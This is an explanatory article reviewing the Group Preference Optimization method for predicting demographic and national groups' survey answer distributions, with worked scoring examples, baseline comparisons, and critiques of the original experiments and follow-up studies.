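# Siyan Zhao's GPO experiments on opinion surveys of demographic and national groups

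## What GPO predicts and how its predictions are scored

Group Preference Optimization (GPO) is a machine-learning method that predicts how a group of people would answer survey questions, given a few of that group's answers to other questions. Siyan Zhao, John Dang and Aditya Grover, computer scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, introduced it in the preprint *Group Preference Optimization* (2023) and presented the final version at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024.

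Zhao and colleagues developed GPO because a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, has one set of default leanings on opinion questions, while the people who use it disagree with each other. Developers can shift those leanings by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on examples of the answers they want. But that takes a lot of data from each group and must be repeated for every new one. Steering, in which the developer tells the model in the prompt which group to answer as, takes less work. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tried this on nine models in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* and found modest gains. Most models moved somewhat closer to the group in the prompt, but a model that matched some groups better than others before steering still did so afterwards.

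In GPO, Zhao and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and train a second, far smaller network on the survey answers of many groups at once. This network learns how groups that gave certain answers to some questions tended to answer others. For a new group, it needs only a handful of answers and no further training.

GPO outputs a set of numbers, not text. The survey tests only compare predicted answer shares with actual ones. Zhao and colleagues propose a next step, in which a developer has the language model write several replies and keeps the one with the highest predicted score for the group.

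### The two datasets

The American data come from OpinionQA, which Santurkar and colleagues built out of the American Trends Panel, a standing panel of about 10,000 people in the United States run by the Pew Research Center. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls between 2017 and 2021, on subjects such as guns, privacy, race and trust in science. For their steering tests they cut the list to 500 questions on which 22 demographic groups often disagree. Zhao and colleagues took over both the 500 questions and the 22 groups, which come from eight attributes:

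| Attribute | Groups |
|---|---|
| Region | Northeast, South |
| Education | College graduate or some postgraduate study, less than high school |
| Gender | Male, female |
| Political ideology | Liberal, conservative, moderate |
| Income | More than $100,000, less than $30,000 |
| Party | Democrat, Republican |
| Race | Black, White, Asian, Hispanic |
| Religion | Protestant, Jewish, Hindu, atheist, Muslim |

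These groups overlap. A Hindu woman in the South who identifies as a Democrat counts towards at least four of them. So the groups GPO learns from (the training groups) and the groups it is tested on (the test groups) can include some of the same people, which can make the test easier. The choice of contentious questions makes it harder, since a method that predicted the national average for everybody would do worse on these 500 questions than on the full list.

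The country data come from GlobalOpinionQA, which Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues compiled at the AI company Anthropic and described in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). It combines 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys with 353 from the World Values Survey, another cross-national survey, for a total of 2,556. Zhao and colleagues report 2,554, perhaps because they kept only questions with answers from the countries they had chosen. Because of limited computing power, they used 14 of the dataset's 138 countries: Nigeria, Egypt, India, China, Japan, Germany, France, Spain, the United States, Canada, Brazil, Argentina, Australia and New Zealand.

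### From a survey question to a prediction

One OpinionQA question asks how worried people are about climate change when they think about the country's future. It has four options: very worried, fairly worried, not too worried, not at all worried. To turn the replies into data, Santurkar and colleagues add them up within each group:

$$D_G(q) = \sum_{h \in G} w_h\, F(h,q)$$

Here $F(h,q)$ is respondent $h$'s answer to question $q$, which can be written as a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others. Pew supplies the weights $w_h$, which sum to 1, to correct for the kinds of people its panel overrepresents or underrepresents. The result is an answer distribution, the share of the group that chose each option. For Hindu respondents on climate change, it is (0.655, 0.258, 0.036, 0.051).

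Zhao and colleagues' code instructions direct users to OpinionQA's notebook for this step, so GPO's American targets presumably use Pew's weights. The country data are rougher. Durmus and colleagues divide the number of a country's respondents who chose an option by the number who answered the question, with no weights in the formula. They also acknowledge that a national average hides a lot of disagreement within the country.

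GPO takes as input a numerical embedding of each question paired with one of its options. To compute it, Zhao and colleagues join the question and option and pass the text through a base model, an ordinary language model used here to represent text. They used two base models, Alpaca-7B and Llama2-13B-chat, with about 7 and 13 billion parameters. The base model computes a list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the embedding is the average of these lists. On OpinionQA with Alpaca-7B, averaging gave an alignment score of 0.946, compared with 0.903 when using only the last token's numbers. The score ranges from 0 to 1, and its formula is given below.

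So the climate question becomes four embeddings, $x_1$ to $x_4$, each paired with one share, $y_1$ to $y_4$. The small network is a transformer, the same general design that language models use. Its input has two parts. The first holds the context examples, which are questions with the target group's actual shares. The second holds the questions to predict, with a zero in place of each share. All four options of a question go into the same part, so GPO never predicts one share after seeing the other three.

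This input doesn't name the group, so GPO can learn about Hindu respondents only from their answers in the context examples. Zhao and colleagues tried adding an embedding of the group's description, but the score on OpinionQA fell, for example from 0.946 to 0.926. They guess that a small network trained only on survey shares lacks the general knowledge it would need to interpret the description of an unfamiliar group.

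They changed the standard transformer in two further ways. It has no markers for position, so shuffling the context examples leaves the prediction unchanged. And the items under prediction cannot influence one another, which means that the network scores each of the four options separately, from its own embedding and the context. Only the last step ties them together. A softmax turns the four raw scores $s_1, \dots, s_4$ into positive shares that sum to 1:

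$$\hat{y}_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

In each round of training, the program picks a training group at random, randomly splits its data into context and targets, predicts the targets, and adjusts the small network to make the actual shares more probable under its predictions. The size of the context varies from round to round (between 10 and 100 samples in the settings Zhao and colleagues report), which prepares the network for new groups with few or many answers. The base model's parameters stay fixed. It computes the embeddings once, before training, and the program stores them.

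### Two ways to measure closeness

For a set of questions $Q$, the alignment score is the average similarity between the predicted and the actual answer distribution:

$$\mathcal{A}(P_1,P_2;Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \mathrm{Sim}\big(P_1(q),P_2(q)\big)$$

Everything then depends on the similarity function, and Zhao and colleagues use a different one for each dataset.

Most OpinionQA answers have an order, and Santurkar and colleagues wanted a measure that takes it into account. Suppose that everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-step scale. One model puts all its probability on "a fair amount", the next step down, and another puts all of it on "not at all". Many common measures of the difference between distributions would call the two models equally wrong. The Wasserstein distance does not. It is the smallest amount of work that turns one distribution into the other,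 where work is the probability moved times the number of steps it travels. The first model is one step off and the second is three. Dividing by the largest possible distance, $N-1$ for $N$ options, and subtracting from 1 gives the similarity:

$$\mathrm{Sim}(P_1,P_2) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{WD}(P_1,P_2)}{N-1}$$

The first model scores 0.667 and the second scores 0. Refusals have no place on the scale, so $N$ leaves them out.

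This scoring treats all steps between adjacent answers as equal. Moving a respondent from "very worried" to "fairly worried" counts as much as moving one from "not too worried" to "not at all worried". The equal spacing is a convention, not a survey finding. Hedging answers complicate the scoring further. For the options "very good", "very bad" and "neither good nor bad", Santurkar and colleagues use the positions 1, 2 and 1.5. The two extremes are then one step apart, but the formula divides by $N-1$, which is 2, so as printed it can't give less than 0.5 on such a question. Zhao and colleagues describe only whole-number positions. Anyone who repeats the test should check which positions and divisor the code uses.

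GlobalOpinionQA has plenty of questions where steps make no sense. One asks whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue, and a fourth option is that it depends on the situation. For this dataset the similarity is

$$\mathrm{Sim}(P_1,P_2) = 1 - \mathrm{JD}(P_1,P_2)$$

where JD is the Jensen-Shannon distance. To compute it, one first averages the two distributions, option by option, into a midpoint $M$, and then measures how far each lies from $M$:

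$$\mathrm{JD}(P_1,P_2) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P_1\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P_2\,\|\,M)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{m_i}$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is more familiar than the Jensen-Shannon distance, but it changes when the two distributions swap places and has no upper limit. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020), which compares models with the spread of human judgments, uses the Jensen-Shannon distance because it is symmetric and stays between 0 and 1.

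Zhao and colleagues justify the switch by saying that the options in GlobalOpinionQA generally have no order and that the dataset supplies no ordinal codes. The second reason seems stronger, because both sample questions in the introduction by Durmus and colleagues are scales of agreement, with "don't know" at the end. On such questions the Jensen-Shannon distance ignores the order of the options, so a prediction that is off by one step scores the same as one that is off by the whole scale. Zhao and colleagues could have used a different measure with this dataset, since Durmus and colleagues note that their method works with any similarity measure. *Mind the Gap* (2026), on language models and Asian public opinion, uses the Wasserstein distance alongside the Hellinger distance and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the square of the Jensen-Shannon distance.

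### One prediction under both measures

Zhao and colleagues give the actual and predicted percentages on the climate question for six groups, including Hindu respondents. GPO had 15 context examples and used Alpaca-7B's embeddings. The scores below were calculated from those percentages and do not appear in the paper.

| Option | Actual share | GPO's prediction | Actual, running total | GPO, running total | Gap between totals |
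|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very worried | 65.5% | 77.1% | 65.5% | 77.1% | 11.6 |
| Fairly worried | 25.8% | 11.2% | 91.3% | 88.3% | 3.0 |
| Not too worried | 3.6% | 7.6% | 94.9% | 95.9% | 1.0 |
| Not at all worried | 5.1% | 4.1% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

When the options are ordered, the Wasserstein distance is the sum of the gaps between the two distributions' running totals, here 0.116 + 0.030 + 0.010 = 0.156. Dividing by 3 gives 0.052, so the score is 1 − 0.052 = 0.948.

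The prediction is less accurate than that score suggests. GPO gets the order of the two largest answers right, but it puts "fairly worried" at less than half its actual share and places 15.6% of the group on the wrong option. The score stays high because each of these respondents is only one option away from the correct one, and the formula then divides that distance by three. Predicting 25% for every option, with no knowledge of the group, would score 0.661 here, so that is a more realistic baseline than zero.

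For the same two distributions, the two KL terms in the Jensen-Shannon formula are 0.0196 and 0.0226 with natural logarithms. Their average is 0.0211, so the distance, which is the square root of the average, is 0.145 and the score is 0.855. With base-2 logarithms, the distance is 0.174 and the score is 0.826. The formula in Zhao and colleagues does not specify the base. In SciPy, a widely used library for scientific computing, the base is optional, and the worked examples in the documentation show that the default is natural logarithms. With natural logarithms, the distance never exceeds 0.833, so even a completely wrong prediction would score 0.167 rather than 0.

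Unlike the Jensen-Shannon score, the Wasserstein score depends on the order of the answers. If "fairly worried" and "not at all worried" traded places on the scale, each keeping its actual and predicted share, the Wasserstein score would drop from 0.948 to 0.877, because matching the predictions to the actual answers would mean moving respondents further along the scale.

So scores on the two datasets cannot be compared. With Alpaca-7B and 80% of the groups in training, GPO averages 0.946 on OpinionQA and 0.799 in a table that Zhao and colleagues label as GlobalOpinionQA (the caption also mentions OpinionQA, but 0.946 is already the OpinionQA figure for that set-up). This gap does not show that countries are harder to predict than American demographic groups, because changing the formula alone lowers the score on the climate question by 0.09 or 0.12, depending on the logarithm, for the same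 prediction. Countries may well be harder to predict, and Zhao and colleagues describe opinion across nations as the more complex case.

Gains over a baseline also depend on the scoring method. For Hindu respondents, GPO beats the flat 25% prediction by 0.287 on the Wasserstein score, 0.255 on the Jensen-Shannon score with base-2 logarithms, and 0.213 with natural logarithms. Rescoring the OpinionQA predictions with the Jensen-Shannon distance would put both datasets on one scale without new training.

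## Results against prompting and fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues compared GPO with seven simpler baselines on the same questions, using each of the two base models. The baselines differ in how they predict a distribution and in whose survey answers they use.

### The baselines and the splits

| Method | How it predicts | Survey answers it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Every option gets the same share. | None |
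| Unprompted base model | The base model answers the question with no mention of a group. | None |
| Steering | The base model answers after a prompt that names the group. | None |
| Few-shot prompt | The base model answers after reading the group's context examples, without the group's name. | Test group |
| Fine-tuning per group | A copy of the base model, fine-tuned on one group's context examples, answers the question. | Test group |
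| Reward model per group | The base model gets an extra output layer, learns from one group's context examples and predicts each option's share. | Test group |
| In-context Finetune | The base model, fine-tuned on many groups, answers after reading the new group's context examples. | Test group and training groups |
| GPO | A small separate network, trained on many groups, reads the new group's context examples. | Test group and training groups |

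A language model normally answers a multiple-choice question by picking one letter. To get a distribution instead, Zhao and colleagues took the model's probability of producing each option's letter as its next token and rescaled these values to sum to 1. They considered only the 200 highest-scoring tokens and gave any option outside that set the lowest score in it. For steering, they tried three wordings (a survey question about the group's attribute with the answer filled in, a short self-description, and an instruction to answer as a member of the group). They reported whichever scored best, which if anything favours steering.

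Per-group fine-tuning trains the model on sampled answers. If 40% of a group chose option A, A is the correct answer in about 40% of the training examples for that question, so the model's next-token probabilities should move towards the shares of the group that chose each option. In-context Finetune is trained the same way, but on all the training groups and with context examples in the prompt. Like GPO, it then needs no further training for a new group.

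The training groups made up 40, 60 or 80% of each dataset, or about 9, 13 or 18 of the 22 American groups and 6, 8 or 11 of the 14 countries. Zhao and colleagues ran each set-up with three random seeds, though they don't say whether a new seed also meant a new choice of groups. With 80% in training, only four or five American groups and about three countries remain for testing, so one unusual group can move the average a lot.

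Every method that used the test group's answers got 15 context examples with Alpaca-7B and 20 with Llama2-13B-chat. Zhao and colleagues used a validation score to decide when to stop training, but they don't describe the validation data. Someone repeating the test would need to know whether the data came from other groups, other questions, or both.

### Scores on the two datasets

GPO scored highest on both datasets with both base models. On OpinionQA, it scored an average of 7.1% higher than In-context Finetune, the second-best method, across the two base models and three splits. Fine-tuning per group did better than the prompting methods and the reward model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have overfit because it had so few examples to learn from.

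Prompting did badly. Without a group in the prompt, Alpaca-7B scored about the same as the uniform guess on OpinionQA, and Llama2-13B-chat scored below it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Llama2's safety training pushes it towards the least harmful option. They also warn that Alpaca's average may hide a leaning towards particular groups. Steering the models by adding the group to the prompt helped somewhat, and slightly more with Llama2 than with Alpaca. With few-shot prompts, which included the group's real answers, the base model scored lower than it did with no information about the group. Zhao and colleagues guess that the format of the prompt was unlike anything in the model's training data.

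The results on GlobalOpinionQA were similar, and GPO's average gain over the second-best method was 8.4%. The main difference was that unprompted Alpaca-7B beat the uniform guess. Its scores also varied more between runs, so Zhao and colleagues suspect that it matches some countries much better than others. Alternatively, they suggest, its answers may be close to those of the average respondent in the dataset.

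The gains of 7.1% on OpinionQA and 8.4% for the countries are hard to check because Zhao and colleagues show the baseline scores only as bars in a chart, without printed numbers. They also don't say whether the gains are relative increases or percentage points. The difference is small on OpinionQA. GPO's three printed scores with Alpaca-7B average 0.931, so the baseline would score 0.869 if the gain is relative and 0.860 if it is in percentage points. For the countries, where the printed scores average 0.806, the baseline would score 0.743 or 0.722. These calculations are only illustrations, because the published gains also include Llama2.

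It is also unclear which baseline the 8.4% refers to. In the main text of the workshop version, Zhao and colleagues name In-context Finetune as the closest competitor on both datasets. But in that version's appendix and in the conference version, In-context Finetune came third on GlobalOpinionQA with Alpaca-7B. Fine-tuning per group probably came second, since the text ranks it above steering and the reward model. If so, a method trained on a single country's answers beat one trained on several countries' answers, which is odd enough that the actual numbers would be worth having.

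### Changes to GPO's design

The printed scores for GPO come from ablations, experiments in which researchers change one part of a system and measure the effect. All of these ablations use Alpaca-7B.

| Version | Dataset | 40% of groups in training | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | OpinionQA | 0.920 ± 0.003 | 0.926 ± 0.013 | 0.946 ± 0.007 |
| With a description of the group | OpinionQA | 0.900 ± 0.003 | 0.916 ± 0.017 | 0.926 ± 0.006 |
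| With the last token's embedding | OpinionQA | | | 0.903 ± 0.014 |
| With last-token and average embeddings joined | OpinionQA | | | 0.942 ± 0.009 |
| GPO | Probably GlobalOpinionQA | 0.798 ± 0.007 | 0.820 ± 0.004 | 0.799 ± 0.015 |
| With an ordinary transformer | Probably GlobalOpinionQA | 0.780 ± 0.009 | 0.782 ± 0.004 | 0.772 ± 0.006 |

The last two rows come from the table with the ambiguous caption.

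The choice of embedding made the largest difference, 0.043. Adding a group description lowered the score in all three splits, though in the 60% split the drop of 0.010 was smaller than the spread between runs.

The ordinary transformer, which lacks both of GPO's changes to the standard design, scored 0.018 to 0.038 below GPO. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. It does show that even an ordinary transformer achieves most of GPO's score when trained on other groups' answers.

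Zhao and colleagues report that scores rose with the number of training groups. This holds for OpinionQA but not for the countries, where the score rose from 0.798 to 0.820 and then fell to 0.799. Only about three countries were left to test on, so this may be due to which countries they happened to be.

### The average of the other groups

GPO has an advantage over most of the baselines that is unrelated to its design. Zhao and colleagues note that the groups share their survey questions, and they describe no questions held out for testing. Training therefore exposes the network to the test questions, along with the training groups' actual answers to them. Because the embedding of a question and option is the same for every group, the network can learn the typical share for each option and use the context examples only to adjust it.

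There are real uses for this. A pollster who has full results for 18 groups and a few answers from a nineteenth could fill in the rest. But then the obvious competitor is the average of the groups that the pollster already has:

$$\hat{P}(q) = \frac{1}{|G_{\text{train}}|} \sum_{g \in G_{\text{train}}} P_g(q)$$

A group average needs no language model, no training and no answers from the new group, but Zhao and colleagues don't report one. The instructions they published with their code cover the language-model baselines and GPO, but don't list a group average or a separate set of test questions. The training script would show how the program divides the questions.

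The climate question from the previous section gives a rough idea of how strong this baseline could be. The table below extends the Wasserstein calculation to all six groups and the other methods. "Other five" is the plain average of the other five groups' actual answers.

| Group | GPO | Other five | Steered Alpaca-7B | Steered Llama2-13B-chat | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| College graduate or some postgraduate study | 0.949 | 0.916 | 0.932 | 0.878 | 0.813 |
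| Less than high school | 0.978 | 0.902 | 0.914 | 0.646 | 0.811 |
| Hindu | 0.948 | 0.902 | 0.718 | 0.762 | 0.661 |
| Jewish | 0.862 | 0.925 | 0.800 | 0.899 | 0.805 |
| Liberal | 0.869 | 0.872 | 0.723 | 0.771 | 0.636 |
| Asian | 0.958 | 0.979 | 0.795 | 0.803 | 0.730 |
| Average | 0.927 | 0.916 | 0.814 | 0.793 | 0.743 |

GPO beats steered Alpaca by 0.113 and the average of the other groups by 0.011. The group average beats GPO for Jewish and Asian respondents, and marginally for liberals. Steered Llama2 also beats GPO for Jewish respondents, but does poorly for almost every other group.

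Zhao and colleagues use these same predictions to argue that GPO adapts to specific groups and doesn't merely learn the overall preferences in the dataset. The percentages partly support this, since GPO's predicted share answering "very worried" ranges from 26.2% for Jewish respondents to 77.1% for Hindu respondents. But the actual shares range only from 39.9% to 68.6%, and the least worried group is respondents without a high-school diploma. For Jewish respondents, the context examples moved GPO's prediction away from the actual share of 48.0%.

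This is one question, which Zhao and colleagues chose as an illustration. GPO's average on it is close to its average over the whole dataset, but the group average could do much better or much worse on other questions, and the choice of contentious questions puts the group average at a disadvantage. A proper test would compute the group average from the training groups in each split, which takes minutes. Until someone does this, it is hard to know how much of GPO's lead over prompting comes from adapting to the new group and how much from having seen the other groups' answers.

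Like GPO, In-context Finetune trains on other groups' answers, so it is a fairer baseline than steering. GPO's 7.1% gain over it on OpinionQA is therefore better evidence for GPO's design than the larger lead over steering.

### Asking for percentages

Steering is also at a disadvantage because its predictions are read from next-token probabilities. Since 2023, several research groups have found that these probabilities poorly reflect what a language model can predict about a group. The alternative, called a verbalized distribution, is to ask the model to state percentages in its reply, such as 25% for A and 45% for B.

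Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared predictions taken from a model's next-token probabilities with percentages the model wrote out. They used questions from OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a new survey about books. They measured total variation distance, the share of the group that a prediction places on the wrong option (15.6% for GPO's prediction about Hindu respondents), so lower is better. With next-token probabilities, GPT-4 scored 0.550, Llama 3 70B 0.495 and GPT-3.5 0.455, all worse than the 0.363 of a uniform guess. With written percentages, they scored 0.229, 0.244 and 0.291 respectively, all better than a uniform guess.

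Only the method of reading out the models' knowledge of the groups had changed, not the knowledge itself. Meister and colleagues showed the effect of the method in a simpler experiment. They told a model that a coin comes up heads with a certain probability and asked it to simulate a flip. Its next-token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the stated odds, but it came much closer when it wrote down the odds or a sequence of 30 flips.

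Next-token probabilities tend to concentrate on one or two options, especially in models trained on human feedback. Flattening GPT-4's probabilities with temperature scaling reduced its distance from 0.550 to 0.273, although Llama 3 hardly improved. This concentration is another possible explanation for why Llama2-13B-chat scored below uniform in Zhao and colleagues' test, since a model that puts most of its probability on one answer will often score worse than a uniform guess, whichever answer it favors. On the climate question, when steered to answer as people without a high-school diploma, Llama2-13B-chat put 92.3% on "not too worried", while the actual share was 23.0%.

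Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, used the same Wasserstein score as Zhao and colleagues on 38 OpinionQA questions. In their main test, they collected single answers rather than next-token probabilities, asking either the same question five times or five paraphrases of it. The five models in their main results averaged 0.725 with repeated questions, 0.752 with paraphrases and 0.835 when the models stated percentages directly. Five answers can only give shares in steps of 20%, which probably accounts for part of the gap. Naming the group in the prompt changed these averages by 0.005 or less.

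The best of the five models, Claude 3.5, reached 0.917 with verbalized percentages, without being given the group's name or any survey answers. That is close to GPO's 0.920 to 0.946, though the questions and groups differ and the 38 questions may well be easier. Kambhatla and colleagues then fitted a regression that corrects a model's percentages towards real ones, and tested it on questions left out of the fitting. The averages rose to between 0.867 and 0.894, and the single-answer methods now did better than verbalized percentages. This simple correction would be a useful comparison for GPO, particularly since it was tested on new questions.

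Later studies mostly agree about verbalized percentages. *SimBench* (2025) found them better than token probabilities for every instruction-tuned model it compared, and both base models in the GPO experiments are instruction-tuned. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) steered three models towards 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey. The Wasserstein scores were 0.765 to 0.804 with next-token probabilities and 0.843 to 0.875 with verbalized percentages.

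Liu and colleagues also caution that the two methods were about equally good at identifying a country's most popular answer, so the gain came from the shape of the distribution. Verbalized distributions are even flatter than real ones, which raises the score when a country's opinions are evenly spread. For Mongolia, a uniform guess alone scores 0.863. On 37% of the questions, the top verbalized answer also differed from the one the model would give, so next-token probabilities are a better guide to how a chatbot will respond. GPO, however, predicts the share of a group that chooses each answer, and the natural prompting equivalent is to ask the model for those shares.

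Zhao and colleagues' few-shot prompt lists the percentages for each example question, but then instructs the model to select one option for the new question. Asking for percentages instead would have matched the examples, and might have kept the prompted model from doing worse than the unprompted one.

Asking for verbalized percentages might not have helped Alpaca-7B, though. The smallest of the five models in Kambhatla and colleagues' main results, OLMo-2-7B, scored 0.654 on OpinionQA with verbalized percentages and 0.726 with paraphrases, the reverse of the general pattern. Small models may be bad at writing down a sensible distribution. So Zhao and colleagues' prompting scores could be fair to Alpaca but a poor guide to how larger or newer models would perform.

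Better prompts would narrow GPO's lead over steering and few-shot prompting, but probably not its lead over In-context Finetune, because training the fine-tuned baselines adjusts their next-token probabilities to match real shares. Results in *BehaviorBench* (2026) are consistent with this. Most general-purpose models came closer to human distributions when they verbalized them than when the researchers sampled answers repeatedly, but models trained on human behaviour tended to do the opposite. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second with sampled answers and last with verbalized distributions.

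## How many answers GPO needs from a new group or person

In the main comparison, every method that learned from the test group got 15 or 20 context examples. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues varied the number up to 200, using Llama2-13B-chat, the GlobalOpinionQA questions for Nigeria, and three random seeds.

GPO's score rose with fewer than 10 examples. The few-shot prompt also improved with more examples, but then levelled off, and its scores varied more between runs. In-context Finetune adapted better than the few-shot prompt but stayed below GPO. Both prompt-based methods can use only as many examples as fit in the base model's context window (how much text it can read at once). Fine-tuning per group and the reward model kept improving with more examples, but slowly.

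These results come from a chart without printed numbers and cover one country and one base model. A country that resembles the training countries should need few examples, and an unusual one might need many. Leaving out each of the 14 countries in turn would show how much the number of examples needed varies.

Parts of the curve may also lie outside the range used to train GPO. The reported settings use 10 to 100 context samples per training round, but the chart runs to 200 and the main claim is about fewer than 10. (The pseudocode allows a wider range, from one sample to all but one.) The average of the training countries would be a natural starting point for the curve, since it uses none of Nigeria's answers.

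### What counts as an example

For a group, each context example is the distribution of its members' answers to one question, so obtaining one requires a poll. Ten examples for Nigeria, for instance, would require a ten-question survey of enough Nigerians to estimate the share of the country that would choose each answer. GPO shortens the questionnaire, but the pollster still has to find respondents, which may be most of the work for a small or scattered group.

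Some of the American groups have very few respondents. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hindus made up 0.9% of respondents and Muslims 0.7% in one Pew survey from the panel behind OpinionQA. In a panel of 10,000, 0.9% is 90 people. With a sample that small, the estimate that 65.5% of Hindus are very worried about climate change would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way, even before weighting.

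Suh and colleagues also measured this noise. They repeatedly resampled each group's respondents with replacement and calculated how much the distribution of answers changed. The average Wasserstein distance was 0.012 for White respondents, 0.079 for Hindus and 0.089 for Muslims. So for the smallest groups, both the context examples and the answers that GPO is scored on are rough estimates.

Zhao and colleagues also leave unclear what they count as one example. For the prompting baselines, they count questions, each with the share of respondents who chose each option. In GPO's algorithm, a context point is a question paired with one option, so with four options per question, 15 points would cover fewer than four questions. They say the number of context samples was the same for all methods, which suggests they counted questions for GPO too. But if GPO got 15 pairs, it had about a quarter of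 the information that the baselines had, and its lead is more impressive than it looks. The same doubt applies to the "fewer than 10" for Nigeria, which could mean two or three questions. Anyone repeating the test should check this in the code first.

GPO needs the training groups' full answers in addition to the new group's examples, as *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) notes in an appendix on GPO. The training groups' answers amount to about 4,500 answer distributions in the smallest OpinionQA set-up (9 groups times 500 questions) and about 9,000 in the largest.

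GPO needs only a few examples from a new group when it is adding that group to an existing collection. Without such a collection, GPO needs far more survey data than per-group fine-tuning or the reward model, which use only the new group's examples.

### Training cost

GPO's transformer has six layers, four attention heads and a feedforward dimension of 128. If its layers are 128 numbers wide throughout, it has roughly a million parameters, compared with 7 or 13 billion in the base models. Zhao and colleagues report that In-context Finetune took about 4.7 times as long to train as GPO on the same graphics card, an Nvidia RTX A6000.

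The gap in training time is smaller than the difference in model size would suggest. One reason is that Zhao's team fine-tuned the base models efficiently, storing the weights at low precision and training only a small set of added weights. They don't report the hours or say whether GPO's time includes computing the embeddings.

In-context Finetune might also have been faster if it had trained directly on the share of people choosing each answer. It learned from sampled answers, so a question has to appear many times before the samples reflect the real shares. Suh and colleagues compared the two approaches using Llama-2-7B. On OpinionQA, the Wasserstein distance to the real answers was 0.110 with 50 copies of each question, 0.107 with 100 copies, and 0.106 with a single copy that carried the actual shares. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many answers they sampled, so it is hard to tell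 how much this would reduce the 4.7.

### Predicting individuals

For individuals, each example is one person's answer to one question. Zhao and colleagues used the 15 surveys in OpinionQA, each on a different topic, and randomly chose 100 respondents and 30 questions from each. For each person, 12 answers served as context and the other 18 as the test. GPO and In-context Finetune trained on 600 of the 1,500 people (40%). All methods used Alpaca-7B.

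Because each person picks only one option, the experiments on individuals used accuracy instead of the alignment score. Accuracy is how often the option with the highest predicted score is the one the person chose. The prompt used to steer the base model listed the person's demographics, such as age, religion, income and political ideology.

GPO had the highest accuracy across the 15 topics. Fine-tuning and the reward model would have needed a separate training run for each person, so Zhao and colleagues tested those two methods only on the gun survey, where GPO was also the most accurate. That survey has 60 people in its test set with 18 scored answers each, or 1,080 answers, so a difference of two or three points there could easily be chance.

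The accuracies appear only as bars on an axis that ends at about 0.6, so even GPO seems to have got around four in ten answers wrong, or more. That isn't surprising, since preferences often vary much more between individuals than between groups, as Zhao and colleagues point out on their project page.

The charts include a line for random guessing, but a better baseline would be the most popular answer among the training people, who presumably answered the same questions. On the climate question, always guessing "very worried" would be right for 39.9% to 68.6% of respondents, depending on which of the six groups they are in, compared with 25% for random guessing. Without that baseline, the test doesn't show how much GPO learned from a person's 12 answers. The context and test questions also come from the same survey, and it is easier to predict someone's views on one gun law from their views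 on other gun laws than to predict their views on privacy.

### Retraining GPO with each country's data kept separate

In *PluralLLM* (2025), Srewa, Tianyu Zhao (not Siyan Zhao) and Elmalaki at the University of California, Irvine, retrained GPO using the same countries and Alpaca-7B embeddings, with 60% of the countries for training and 40% for testing. To avoid collecting every group's answers in one place, they used federated learning. Each country trains a copy of the network on its own data and sends only the updated parameters to a server, which averages the copies and sends the result back.

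On average over four runs, the federated version scored about 4% higher than ordinary GPO on the test countries. By the researchers' measure, it also converged 46% faster, in 634 rounds compared with 1,180 epochs (passes through the training countries).

But a round involves more training than an epoch, because every country trains for six local epochs before the server averages the copies. By round 634, each country had gone through 3,804 local epochs, about three times as many as in the ordinary version. The speed-up is therefore in the number of exchanges with the server, which matters when communication is slow, but the total computation probably went up. The extra training could also explain the higher score. Testing this would require giving ordinary GPO the same number of updates.

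A smaller problem is that the printed scoring formula averages the Jensen-Shannon distance itself, without subtracting it from 1, so a higher score would mean a worse prediction. This is probably a misprint, since Srewa and colleagues treat higher scores as better. Their experiment still shows that a second team could train GPO and get it to work on unseen countries. It doesn't test how many examples GPO needs, and it has no language-model baselines.

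In a follow-up paper, *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) used the trained predictor to fill gaps in GlobalOpinionQA, which has each country's answers to only some of the questions. The predictor estimates a country's missing answers from a few of its other answers. This is a natural use for GPO, but *APPA* then treats the estimates as the correct answers when training and scoring language models. High scores in that study therefore show agreement with the predictor's estimates, which may or may not match the views of the people surveyed.

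### Predicting a group without any of its answers

Suh and colleagues' method needs no answers from the new group. They fine-tuned language models to predict what share of a group chooses each answer, given the question and the group's name. Their training data, called SubPOP, contain about 71,000 answer distributions, covering 3,229 questions from Pew surveys that are not in OpinionQA and the same 22 groups that Zhao and colleagues used.

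They tested four models, from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3-70B, on the 500 OpinionQA questions and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. The numbers below are average Wasserstein distances, so lower is better. The last row shows the noise from resampling the actual respondents, which is roughly the best any method could achieve.

| Prediction | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
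|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Best prompt for each model | 0.138 to 0.173 | 0.160 to 0.206 |
| Fine-tuned models | 0.094 to 0.106 | 0.096 to 0.121 |
| Resampled respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Subtracting these distances from 1 probably gives alignment scores. The printed formula doesn't divide by the number of steps on the scale, but the reported distances probably do include that division, because a uniform guess would be unlikely to average 0.178 without it (on the climate question, it would average 0.77). If the conversion is right, the fine-tuned models score 0.894 to 0.906 on OpinionQA, compared with GPO's 0.920 to 0.946 on the same questions.

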